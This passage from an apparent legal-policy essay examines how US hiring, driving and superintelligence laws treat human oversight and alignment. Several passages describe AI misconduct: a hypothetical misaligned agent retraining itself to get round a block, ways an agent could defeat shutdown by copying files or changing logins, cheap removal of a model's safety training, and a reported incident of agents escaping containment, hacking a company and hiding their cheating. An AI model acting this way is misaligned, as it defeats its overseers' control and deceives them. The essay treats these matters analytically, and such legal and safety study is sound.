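Mitchell thinks the new wording is worse. She finds "implicit objective" unclear and guesses that it might refer to a system that is asked to make a sandwich and sets itself the objective of fetching the bread. She also objects that the OECD removed the people who build AI from the definition, which makes the technology seem to exist apart from its makers and encourages hype.

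Her complaint about clarity is fair, since even the OECD's examples describe rather different things. But a law can hold makers responsible without mentioning them in its definition of AI, because it can name developers and users in the provisions that set out their duties. Under the older phrase, a lawyer for a company with a misaligned agent could dispute whether the definition covers the agent. The newer phrase removes that argument, so the OECD's change was an improvement on scope.

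### Where the definitions still apply

| Definition | Phrase at issue | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g) | "without significant human oversight" | AI in Government Act of 2020; Advancing American AI Act of 2022; M-25-21 |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | "human-defined objectives" | Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 |
| OECD, since 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, in similar words |

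Presidents Biden and Trump used the definition in section 9401(3) in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, according to Walker. One was Executive Order 14179, in which President Trump called for a national plan on AI. M-25-21 is based partly on that order but uses the definition in section 238(g). Walker calls this a mistake because he considers section 238(g) outdated. OMB's reply to the earlier comments suggests a better explanation, which is that the AI in Government Act, which requires the memorandum, also uses section 238(g).

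Courts have given little guidance on either definition. Dalton reports that no court has significantly interpreted section 238(g), and Walker's entry on section 9401(3) cites no court decision. One likely reason is that these laws and orders mostly govern how federal agencies organise their own work. M-25-21 expressly creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a person harmed by an agency's software would usually sue under another law.

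If a case depended on section 238(g), the judge would not have to accept OMB's note about oversight. The note applies only for the purposes of the memorandum, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after *Loper Bright*. Whether a supervised agent met the definition would then depend on the word "or" and on items 2 to 5.

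## Rules that stop where a human supervises: hiring tools and driver assistance

The words "without significant human oversight" in section 238(g) rarely determine whether a system counts as AI, because the rest of the definition covers most supervised systems. Some state and city rules, however, do not apply to a system if a person stays in charge. New York City regulates hiring software only if the employer gives it enough weight relative to human judgement. California's motor vehicle department at first accepted that its rules for testing autonomous vehicles did not cover a Tesla feature that needs a supervising driver. In both cases, whether the rules applied depended largely on the company's own account of the human's role.

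### New York's test for hiring tools

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in New York City. An independent auditor must check the tool every year for unequal results by sex and race. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

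Software is such a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or similar output.
- The employer considers several criteria and gives the tool's output more weight than any other.
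- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

An employer that screens CVs this way at the first stage needs an audit even if people make the final choice. But the law doesn't cover a score that has the same weight as the interview, because the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion.

Suppose an employer has the aligned agent score applicants from 0 to 100. The agent's score counts for 30% of the total, and staff marks for an interview and a written test count for 35% each. Because the agent's score has the lowest weight, the law doesn't cover the tool unless the employer also uses it to overrule someone. But if the staff give almost everybody 72 on both, an applicant with 90 from the agent ends up with 77.4, and one with 40 ends up with 62.4. The agent has in effect chosen between them, because a criterion with a low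 official weight can still decide the outcome when the other marks barely vary.

The misaligned copy would have the same legal status. Both copies would come under the law if the employer raised the weight of their scores to 40% and cut the other weights to 30% each. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) observe in *Auditing Work* that "assisting" is a feature of how people organise hiring, not of the software. Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different duties.

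For the rule to apply, a computer must also choose at least some of the inputs or their weights. A scorecard would meet this condition if a computer fitted it to past hiring records, but a formula whose weights a manager wrote by hand would not, even if the manager meant to discriminate.

Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the draft rule and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Civil rights and other non-profit groups often asked the city to delete "substantially assist", because employers could use the phrase to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew the law's history said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. A wider definition would bring auditors more clients, but the public comments support their account of what each group wanted.

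### Why silence didn't prove a violation

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded to the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct errors.

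Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. If no audit was found for an employer, it might not use such software, or might use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted its audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the rest are violating the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

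When the non-profit Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have had no such software, so the replies don't prove evasion. Another employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. A few posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on software, but that alone doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

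Publishing a poor audit result could also invite a lawsuit, which gave employers a reason to stay silent that was unrelated to human supervision. The audits compare groups by an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the companion interviews said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The definition therefore doesn't fully explain the low number of audits.

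The Cornell sample consisted mostly of employers that hire graduates for professional jobs, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for much longer and found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but some of that software may never score anyone, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure violations either.

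### What the city's inspectors missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

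Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the city's technology office could have helped determine whether particular tools fell under the law, but that the department did not consistently use that help. They add that enforcement often relies on employers to identify themselves.

Better complaint handling would solve only part of the problem, because an applicant who doesn't know how much weight the employer gave a score can hardly complain that it was too much. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and plans to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Those steps would be more useful than checking websites, because an inspector could ask a recruiter why a particular applicant was rejected.

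### How California and Colorado treat human review

California's privacy agency wrote a more demanding test of human involvement. Its rules give people rights to information about "automated decisionmaking technology" and to opt out of some uses. The technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains, a reviewer counts as involved only if that person:

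- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses it, together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

The last condition rules out a junior employee who is only allowed to click "approve". The second is harder to enforce, because a reviewer can open a file for five seconds and claim to have analyzed it.

An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, would also have covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that this exceeded the agency's legal powers and that the right to opt out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025. Lawyers now advise businesses, for example in a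 National Law Review article, that enough human involvement keeps a tool outside the definition.

The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed the term "artificial intelligence". One commenter feared that companies would then call their algorithms AI to escape the rules. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making. The rules would therefore cover a formula as simple as Robodebt's if a California business applied it without human involvement.

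In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing and some other matters. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law does not cover software that only summarises or organises information for a human reader.

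Under the Colorado law, human review is mainly a duty, as it is under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A rejected applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, authority and access to the main evidence, and must not "default to the system output". An employer can still try to claim an exemption based on human supervision. ZwillGen, a US law firm, suggests that a company might argue that its software doesn't materially influence the result if staff independently review every output and its inputs. That argument looks weak if the reviewers begin with a ranked list.

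The three laws would treat the same recruitment agent differently. In the table, a trained recruiter reads every application alongside the agent's ranking and can change the order.

| Law | What brings a tool under the law | The agent whose ranking a recruiter reviews | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The output replaces, outweighs or overrules other factors | Outside, unless the ranking outweighs everything else or overrules the recruiter | In force since July 2023 |
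| California | A business decides without human involvement | Outside, if the recruiter meets all three conditions | Rules took effect in January 2026; duties for existing tools begin in January 2027 |
| Colorado | The output materially influences a decision | Probably covered | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Colorado date may still be delayed because the AI company xAI has challenged the state's law in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

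### Tesla's supervising driver

Carmakers classify driving automation using SAE J3016, a standard with six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 the car controls both, but the driver must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. The levels describe who is responsible for what, so a poor Level 4 car may drive worse than a good Level 2 car.

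Under California law, technology is autonomous if it can drive a car with no person actively controlling or monitoring it. In late 2020 Tesla wrote to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about City Streets, a feature in its "Full Self-Driving" package that steers the car through ordinary traffic. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla said the feature could not recognise or respond to things such as emergency vehicles, road debris and construction zones. It would remain at Level 2 even after its release to all customers. CarBuzz reported that Tesla concluded the feature did not make a car autonomous "under the DMV's definition".

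This classification meant Tesla had less to report to California. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies that tested autonomous vehicles had to report collisions and disengagements, which are times when the automation stopped or the test driver took over. Tesla had 32 vehicles registered with the DMV but routinely reported few or no autonomous miles, according to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*, a repost of a news report from January 2022. Meanwhile, its customers were trying out the new software on public roads. Tesla might learn something each time a customer took the wheel, but the state's reports did not include these takeovers.

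The DMV initially agreed that the feature was outside its testing rules because a human driver had to monitor it. In January 2022 the department told a state senator that it was "revisiting" that decision. It also pursued Tesla over its advertising, concluding in December 2025 that some of it did not match what the cars could do, as described in SlashGear's *California Demands Tesla Stop Calling Its Cars 'Self-Driving'*. Two months later the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid a suspension of its licence to sell cars there.

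The advertising case didn't depend on whether the car was autonomous. The name "Full Self-Driving" can mislead a buyer because the car needs a supervisor. Tesla's statement that a driver must always watch helped it under the testing rules but hurt it in the advertising case.

### Finished product or unfinished self-driving car

Law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) that the state's DMV should have applied those rules to Tesla's system. He points out that California's law provides for testing autonomous vehicles with a person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. If that person's presence made the vehicle non-autonomous, the rules for testing with a driver would cover no vehicles. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, raises the same problem for the claim that oversight makes a system non-autonomous.

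Smith distinguishes what a system can do now from what its developer hopes it will do. Tesla's feature works today as driver assistance, but its name and the label "beta" suggest an unfinished self-driving system. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the company needed a public beta because it could not test every configuration itself. Later versions of the SAE standard also support Smith by warning against classifying a self-driving feature as driver assistance merely because a person supervises its road tests. The version in California's regulations lacked that warning.

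California had accepted similar reasoning before. In December 2016 Uber tested cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars were not autonomous because they needed a human driver. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber later obtained a permit. Smith argued at the time that Uber's cars were on the road to develop the technology, while most Tesla owners just wanted to get somewhere. He thought this difference had narrowed by 2021, when Tesla was choosing customers to try its beta software.

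His argument is convincing for a test programme but harder to apply to a finished product. Tesla told the DMV that the released feature would stay at Level 2, and a company may sincerely hope to build a driverless car one day while selling driver assistance now. If legal status depended on the company's ambitions, two identical cars could be classified differently because one manufacturer was more optimistic. The DMV's first approach had a similar flaw, since identical cars could be classified differently if one company described the person at the wheel as a test driver and the other as a customer.

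### A federal rule that covers supervised cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes that happened while an automated driving system was running or within 30 seconds of its last use. The order covered Level 2 systems as well as self-driving vehicles, so a Tesla crash in San Francisco could appear in the federal data even if California's testing rules did not require a report. NHTSA loosened the order in 2025 but kept Level 2 systems in it.

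The order depends on whether the software was running, which the car's records can show. A driver may grab the wheel just before impact, and without the 30-second window, the manufacturer could then say the crash happened under human control.

Crash reports are a limited substitute for the state's testing data. They don't include near misses in which a driver took over in time, or how far each company's cars travelled. Manufacturers whose cars transmit data automatically also learn of more crashes than others do, so a longer list of crashes doesn't prove that a system is more dangerous. But the order gives regulators some evidence of how well supervision works, which they can't get from a company's statement that a driver is in charge.

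### How well people supervise machines

People often rely too much on a machine that is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid missed events that it failed to report and followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

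In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) studied the same problem in hiring by having 181 professional recruiters assess CVs with help from AI of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, accepted its recommendations more readily and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. If this result holds more widely, an employer that replaces a clumsy agent with a well-aligned one may get worse supervision from the same staff.

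People don't always over-rely on automated systems. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. Whether people over-rely on a system probably depends on the kind of error it makes. A recruiter would soon distrust an agent that recommended a plumber for a surgeon's job, but might never notice if it left out some applicants' qualifications.

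Drivers have similar trouble staying alert. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA had concluded that the checks on drivers' attention might not prevent misuse of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. These cases show that a person in the driver's seat may not be supervising at all. They don't show how often supervision fails, since successful interventions rarely make the news.

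On a strict reading, the hiring rules already deal with some of this. New York's law covers a recruiter who accepts every ranking without reading the applications, because that recruiter relies solely on the tool. California would not count that recruiter as human involvement. But this is hard for applicants to prove, because they see only a rejection and not how the employer's staff work. The declared role is therefore usually accepted unless an inspector investigates.

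How often recruiters change the agent's rankings wouldn't be enough to show an inspector whether they check them. If a recruiter approves 1,000 rankings and changes none, either the agent is excellent or the recruiter isn't looking. A better test would be to add, say, 20 fictitious applications with obvious errors in the agent's assessment and count how many the recruiter catches. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to keep screeners alert.

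### The case for exempting supervised systems

Despite these problems, lawmakers can reasonably treat supervised systems more lightly. New York's officials checked only 32 companies in two years and missed most of the possible problems. If the law had covered every program that helps a recruiter, they would have had far more tools to check, many of them harmless. Limiting the law to software that dominates or replaces human judgement lets officials focus on decisions that may get no other review. An error in such software can also affect thousands of applicants before anyone notices.

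An exemption can also improve how businesses behave. A California business that wants to stay outside the rules has to find reviewers who understand the output, give them time to look at other evidence and let them change the decision. If it really does this, applicants get some of the protection the law was meant to provide. Employers remain liable under ordinary discrimination law whether or not a hiring tool meets the definition.

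The argument is weaker when the exemption frees a company from all reporting duties. Regulators then learn least about the systems whose safety depends on human attention, and they can't easily tell when that attention has lapsed. A law could spare supervised systems from costly audits but still require a short record of who reviews the decisions and how often they change them. Similarly, EU providers must still register systems that perform only minor tasks in high-risk fields. The federal crash order also requires reports about Level 2 cars without making their manufacturers obtain a testing permit.

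### A supervised system is not necessarily an aligned one

Whether a system is aligned is a separate question from whether people supervise it. Suppose an employer trusts the aligned agent enough to let it reject applicants on its own. The agent follows the employer's criteria faithfully, but all three hiring laws would cover it because no person reviews its decisions. A more cautious employer has the misaligned copy rank applicants but gives a trained recruiter the final say. That copy could fall outside the rules in New York and California, even though it quietly favours graduates of one university.

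This result may be sensible if the recruiter notices and corrects the bias. If not, the exemption covers the worse of the two systems, and nothing in the law's definition would reveal the mistake.

These rules therefore don't support the worry that alignment takes systems out of the law. If anything, reliability makes coverage more likely, because people give more authority to systems they trust. An employer that finds the aligned agent's scores accurate may raise their weight from 30% to 40%, which would bring the tool under New York's law. Similarly, if Tesla's software became good enough for the company to offer it without a supervising driver, the car would come under California's rules for autonomous vehicles.

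## US bills that define superintelligence

Two bills in the US Congress define "artificial superintelligence", which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. Unlike the hiring rules in New York and California, neither definition depends on whether a person supervises the system. But one refers to human control, so a superintelligence that people could reliably control might fall outside it.

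Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that their bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the current one passes them.

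### The two definitions

Under S. 2938, artificial superintelligence is AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially show a capacity to change or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and so put humanity in serious danger of a new kind.

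The other bill requires only one of two capabilities. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that people can easily modify to do so. It also covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The text they introduced later in the month seems slightly narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first capability as beating people in most domains or tasks, so a system that only equalled them would no longer meet it. Press accounts of the introduced text do not mention ease of modification.

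| | S. 2938 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system superintelligent | All three characteristics | Either of two capabilities |
| Does the definition mention human control of the system? | Yes, in the third characteristic | No |
| Consequence of the label | Study and advice to Congress | Permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Rules for other advanced systems | Compulsory testing above 10^26 training operations | A pause from 10^25 training operations upwards, then federal approval |

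### Whether a controllable superintelligence escapes S. 2938

Suppose future versions of the two freight agents outperform people at most tasks, can run the wholesaler's whole business for months, and can write software well enough to retrain themselves. The aligned copy asks a manager before it changes anything about itself and accepts the answer. The misaligned copy retrains itself to get round a block on its preferred carrier.

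Both copies have the first two characteristics. The aligned copy's developer could argue that the copy lacks the third, because it never changes itself independently and people keep full control of it. If that argument succeeded, the system would fall outside the definition because it was aligned.

The argument is hard to win because the third characteristic refers to a *capacity*. A locksmith who would never burgle a house still has the capacity to do it. Similarly, the aligned copy has the skill to rewrite itself and escape control, but alignment changes its disposition to use that skill. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" weaken the requirement further, so a regulator would not have to show that the aligned copy has ever changed itself without permission, or that it probably will.

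The developer has a better argument if the agent, as installed, can no longer modify itself. The developer could keep the agent off the computers used for training and store the model where the agent cannot alter it. But if an employee could restore the agent's access in an afternoon, the agent "can easily be modified" to regain the capacity, and the definition still covers it. A controllable superintelligence therefore falls outside the definition only if its controls would also withstand people's attempts to remove them.

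On such a broad reading, the third characteristic would add very little to the other two, because almost any superhuman model can write code. To give it some effect, a court might look for a realistic way the system could change itself and get out of control, such as having a password to its own training software. That reading would be reasonable, but it would make the label depend on security. The definition would cover both copies if they had the password, but might cover neither if they didn't.

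The closing words about risks to humanity could help the developer if a court treated them as a separate condition. They would also help the misaligned copy's developer, because favoring one carrier is unlikely to threaten humanity. The more natural reading is that the danger lies in a superhuman system's capacity to escape control, which both copies have.

S. 2938 also repeats the phrase "human-defined objectives" from section 9401(3), but it describes AI as technology that "enables" a device to work towards such objectives. Like "can" in section 9401(3), "enables" would still cover a superintelligence that had replaced those objectives with its own.

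### What counts as easy modification

The phrase "can easily be modified" matters more for a model's restraint than for its abilities, because it might take very little work to make a superhuman model disobedient, while making a weak model superhuman would take a huge amount. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of a version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and the model kept its general abilities.

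S. 2938 does not define "easily", so a judge would have to decide whose effort counts and how much effort is still easy. The developer's own engineers might remove the aligned agent's restraint in a day, while a customer who can only type instructions to it might never manage. Suppose the agent cost $500 million to train, and someone with a copy of its weights could make it ignore its operator for $5,000, or 0.001% of the training cost. That would clearly be easy. If the change cost $50 million, most criminals could not afford it but a hostile government could. A threshold based on what likely attackers can spend would make more sense than a share of the training cost, because attackers' budgets do not rise with the cost of training.

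Even with a clear threshold, a developer would find it hard to prove that nobody can easily modify its model. A regulator could give a team of experts the weights, $1 million and three months to defeat the agent's restraint. If the team succeeded, the regulator would know that the model can be easily modified, but if it failed, the regulator would know only that this team had not done it with the methods then available. S. 2938 would provide some of this evidence, because it requires tests by experts as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Those tests must be at least as tough as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) that officials expect in real use.

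A developer that keeps the weights private can partly make up for the remaining uncertainty by refusing to let customers retrain the agent, watching for misuse and withdrawing the model if someone discovers a new attack. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers, so the model itself would have to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet.

A law could reasonably presume that a model with public weights is easy to modify unless its developer proves otherwise. Two equally aligned superhuman agents might then have different legal status because only one has public weights. That difference would be justified, since a regulator has to consider how other people could change the agent.

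### Why the Sanders and Casar ban ignores alignment

The Sanders and Casar bill would make both superhuman copies illegal. It defines superintelligence by ability alone, and obedience does not reduce a system's ability to outperform people or to plan the overthrow of a government.

The sponsors' public case for the bill is narrower than this definition. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the aim is to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". But the bill would also ban a superintelligence that people could control perfectly.

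*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers a British bill that would impose a similar ban. The bill's supporters also emphasise control. One of them, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, described superintelligence as a rogue power "under no one's command". If a legal definition used that description, a developer could escape the law by showing that its system obeyed somebody.

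There are good reasons to leave obedience out of the definition. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner would be more useful for a coup than one that ignored him, and the sponsors' summary mentions overthrowing the US government. Regulators also have no test that could confirm a system's alignment in general. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". On that view, a real chance of building an aligned superintelligence does not justify trying to build one.

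The sponsors' summary also mentions "subverting shutdown commands" outside the definition, as an example of the dangerous capabilities whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. This capability would be difficult to remove completely, because an agent might defeat a shutdown command by copying its files to another computer or changing who can log in, and a useful agent needs both skills for ordinary work. Alignment training could make the agent unwilling to use these skills against its operator, but the agent would still have them. So in practice the agency might supervise a change in the agent's disposition, which the law would describe as the removal of a capability.

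### Precursors to superintelligence

The introduced bill would also ban systems that fall well short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined in the bill as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions.

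These are capacities too, so the ban might cover even today's freight agents. An aligned agent that has never lied to the wholesaler can still write a convincing lie, such as dialogue for a fraudster in a crime novel. It would be hard to build a good language model that can't do this. An agent can also automate AI research without disobeying anyone, if its developer tells it to design a better model.

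The third characteristic in S. 2938 requires a capacity to change "independently", which might exclude an agent that could only help its developers carry out changes they had ordered. The first precursor in the Sanders and Casar bill has no such limit. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The Sanders and Casar bill uses that term once without defining it, so the drafters of the skinny bill would have to decide whether the term covers improvement under close human direction.

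### Objections to the ban

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would ban systems "for what they could do rather than the harm they have done". But laws on very dangerous things often work this way. The state can seize a nuclear weapon before anyone sets it off, and Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing one.

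Schlangen's other main objection is stronger. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which nearly matches the wording of the first precursor. By their own description, the bill would ban AI that leading companies already have. A ban on any system with the capacity to deceive people would also leave few language models available for medical research, although Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, which makes an unclear boundary more worrying for engineers.

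Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, wants an AI agency and might accept a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a response to the September announcement, Marcus (2026) argues that "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad". He also says that it would leave the United States behind and that its sponsors are naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people. Marcus's phrase "all research" is an overstatement, since scientists can study the risks of superintelligence without building it, though the ban on funding such systems would discourage some of that work.

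Marcus prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre's proposal would let developers build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance" to an independent authority that the systems had enough alignment, control and oversight. The rule would still cover the aligned copy, because it defines systems by their abilities and autonomy. But the aligned copy's developer could get permission to build it, while the misaligned copy's developer could not. Marcus thinks this would give companies a reason to work on alignment, whereas a permanent ban offers nothing to a company that succeeds.

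Aguirre's wording requires proof before anyone develops the system, when there is nothing to test. The authority would have to judge from weaker models, and the experiments on Claude suggest that good conduct in familiar situations is a poor guide to conduct in new ones. For some years, the proposal might therefore block as much development as the ban would. But the authority could lift the restriction once the evidence improved, without waiting for Congress to pass another law.

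A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". Under that approach, success in alignment research would help to end the prohibition, but a single well-behaved system would not be exempt while the prohibition was in force.

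### How S. 2938 uses disobedience and deception

S. 2938 imposes the same duties on a developer whether or not its system counts as superintelligence. They apply to anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system for commercial use that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The developer must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refuses may not release the system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The two agents have equal training compute, so these duties apply to both or to neither.

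Disobedience and deception matter at the next stage, when the department estimates how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One kind of incident is loss of control, which includes acting against instructions, pursuing goals that people did not intend and subverting a shutdown. It also includes other unpredictable behaviour, but only if the system behaves "so as to be harmful to humanity". Another kind is scheming, which means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding what the system can do. The misaligned agent's forbidden bookings would count as loss of control, but the aligned agent's surprising choice of a cheaper route would not, because it is harmless and within its instructions.

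Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that would fit several parts of this definition. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The agents were working on the assigned task, so a test that looked only at their final goal could have missed the problem.

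S. 2938 covers systems before they are tested, so the aligned copy gets a better report but stays in the programme, where officials could find out whether a later update had made it worse. If the bill covered only systems that disobey or deceive, officials would need the test results before they had the power to order the tests, and a developer could keep an untested system out of the programme by claiming it was obedient.

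Applying the definition of loss of control would take some common sense. It covers any behaviour contrary to the instructions of either designers or operators, however little harm results. Read literally, it would include an aligned agent that sent the wrong container because it misread a number. It would also include one that refused the wholesaler's order to forge a customs form, even if it refused because of limits its developer had set. A programme that only counted incidents would count that refusal against the agent, even though it was good behaviour.

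A bad test result also has few direct consequences under the bill. S. 2938 contains no penalty for causing incidents and no duty to report incidents in ordinary use. A developer that cooperates with the tests could release the misaligned copy even after it had failed badly. The department would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, with options such as licences. It would also prepare options, including nationalisation, for dealing with superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise. If Congress then applied such measures only to systems that met the bill's definition of superintelligence, developers would have a strong reason to argue in court about what "potentially" and "plausibly" mean.

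## Tame animals of dangerous species: the circus elephant case

An English court faced a version of the alignment question in 1957, when a circus argued that its trained elephants were too gentle to count as dangerous animals. The judge agreed that they were gentle but held that the law had to treat them like any other elephants.

### The elephant and the dog

In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus*, Mr and Mrs Behrens, who were both under a metre tall, worked as an exhibit in a booth at a funfair beside the circus. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Behrens And Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, six female Burmese elephants walked past the booth several times a day with their trainer and grooms. The couple's manager had brought in a small dog, against the circus's rules. The dog ran out and snapped at one elephant, which turned and chased it, and some of the others followed. The booth collapsed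 and seriously injured Mrs Behrens, though no elephant had attacked anyone directly.

The circus denied that its elephants were wild or dangerous and blamed the person who had let the dog in. ICLR's *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), the official law report, describes the elephant involved as a "tame Burmese circus elephant". The judge, Patrick Devlin, accepted that she was no more dangerous than a cow and that her training made her easier to stop. He still held the circus liable, just as if it had let a wild elephant loose in the funfair.

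### Why her training made no difference

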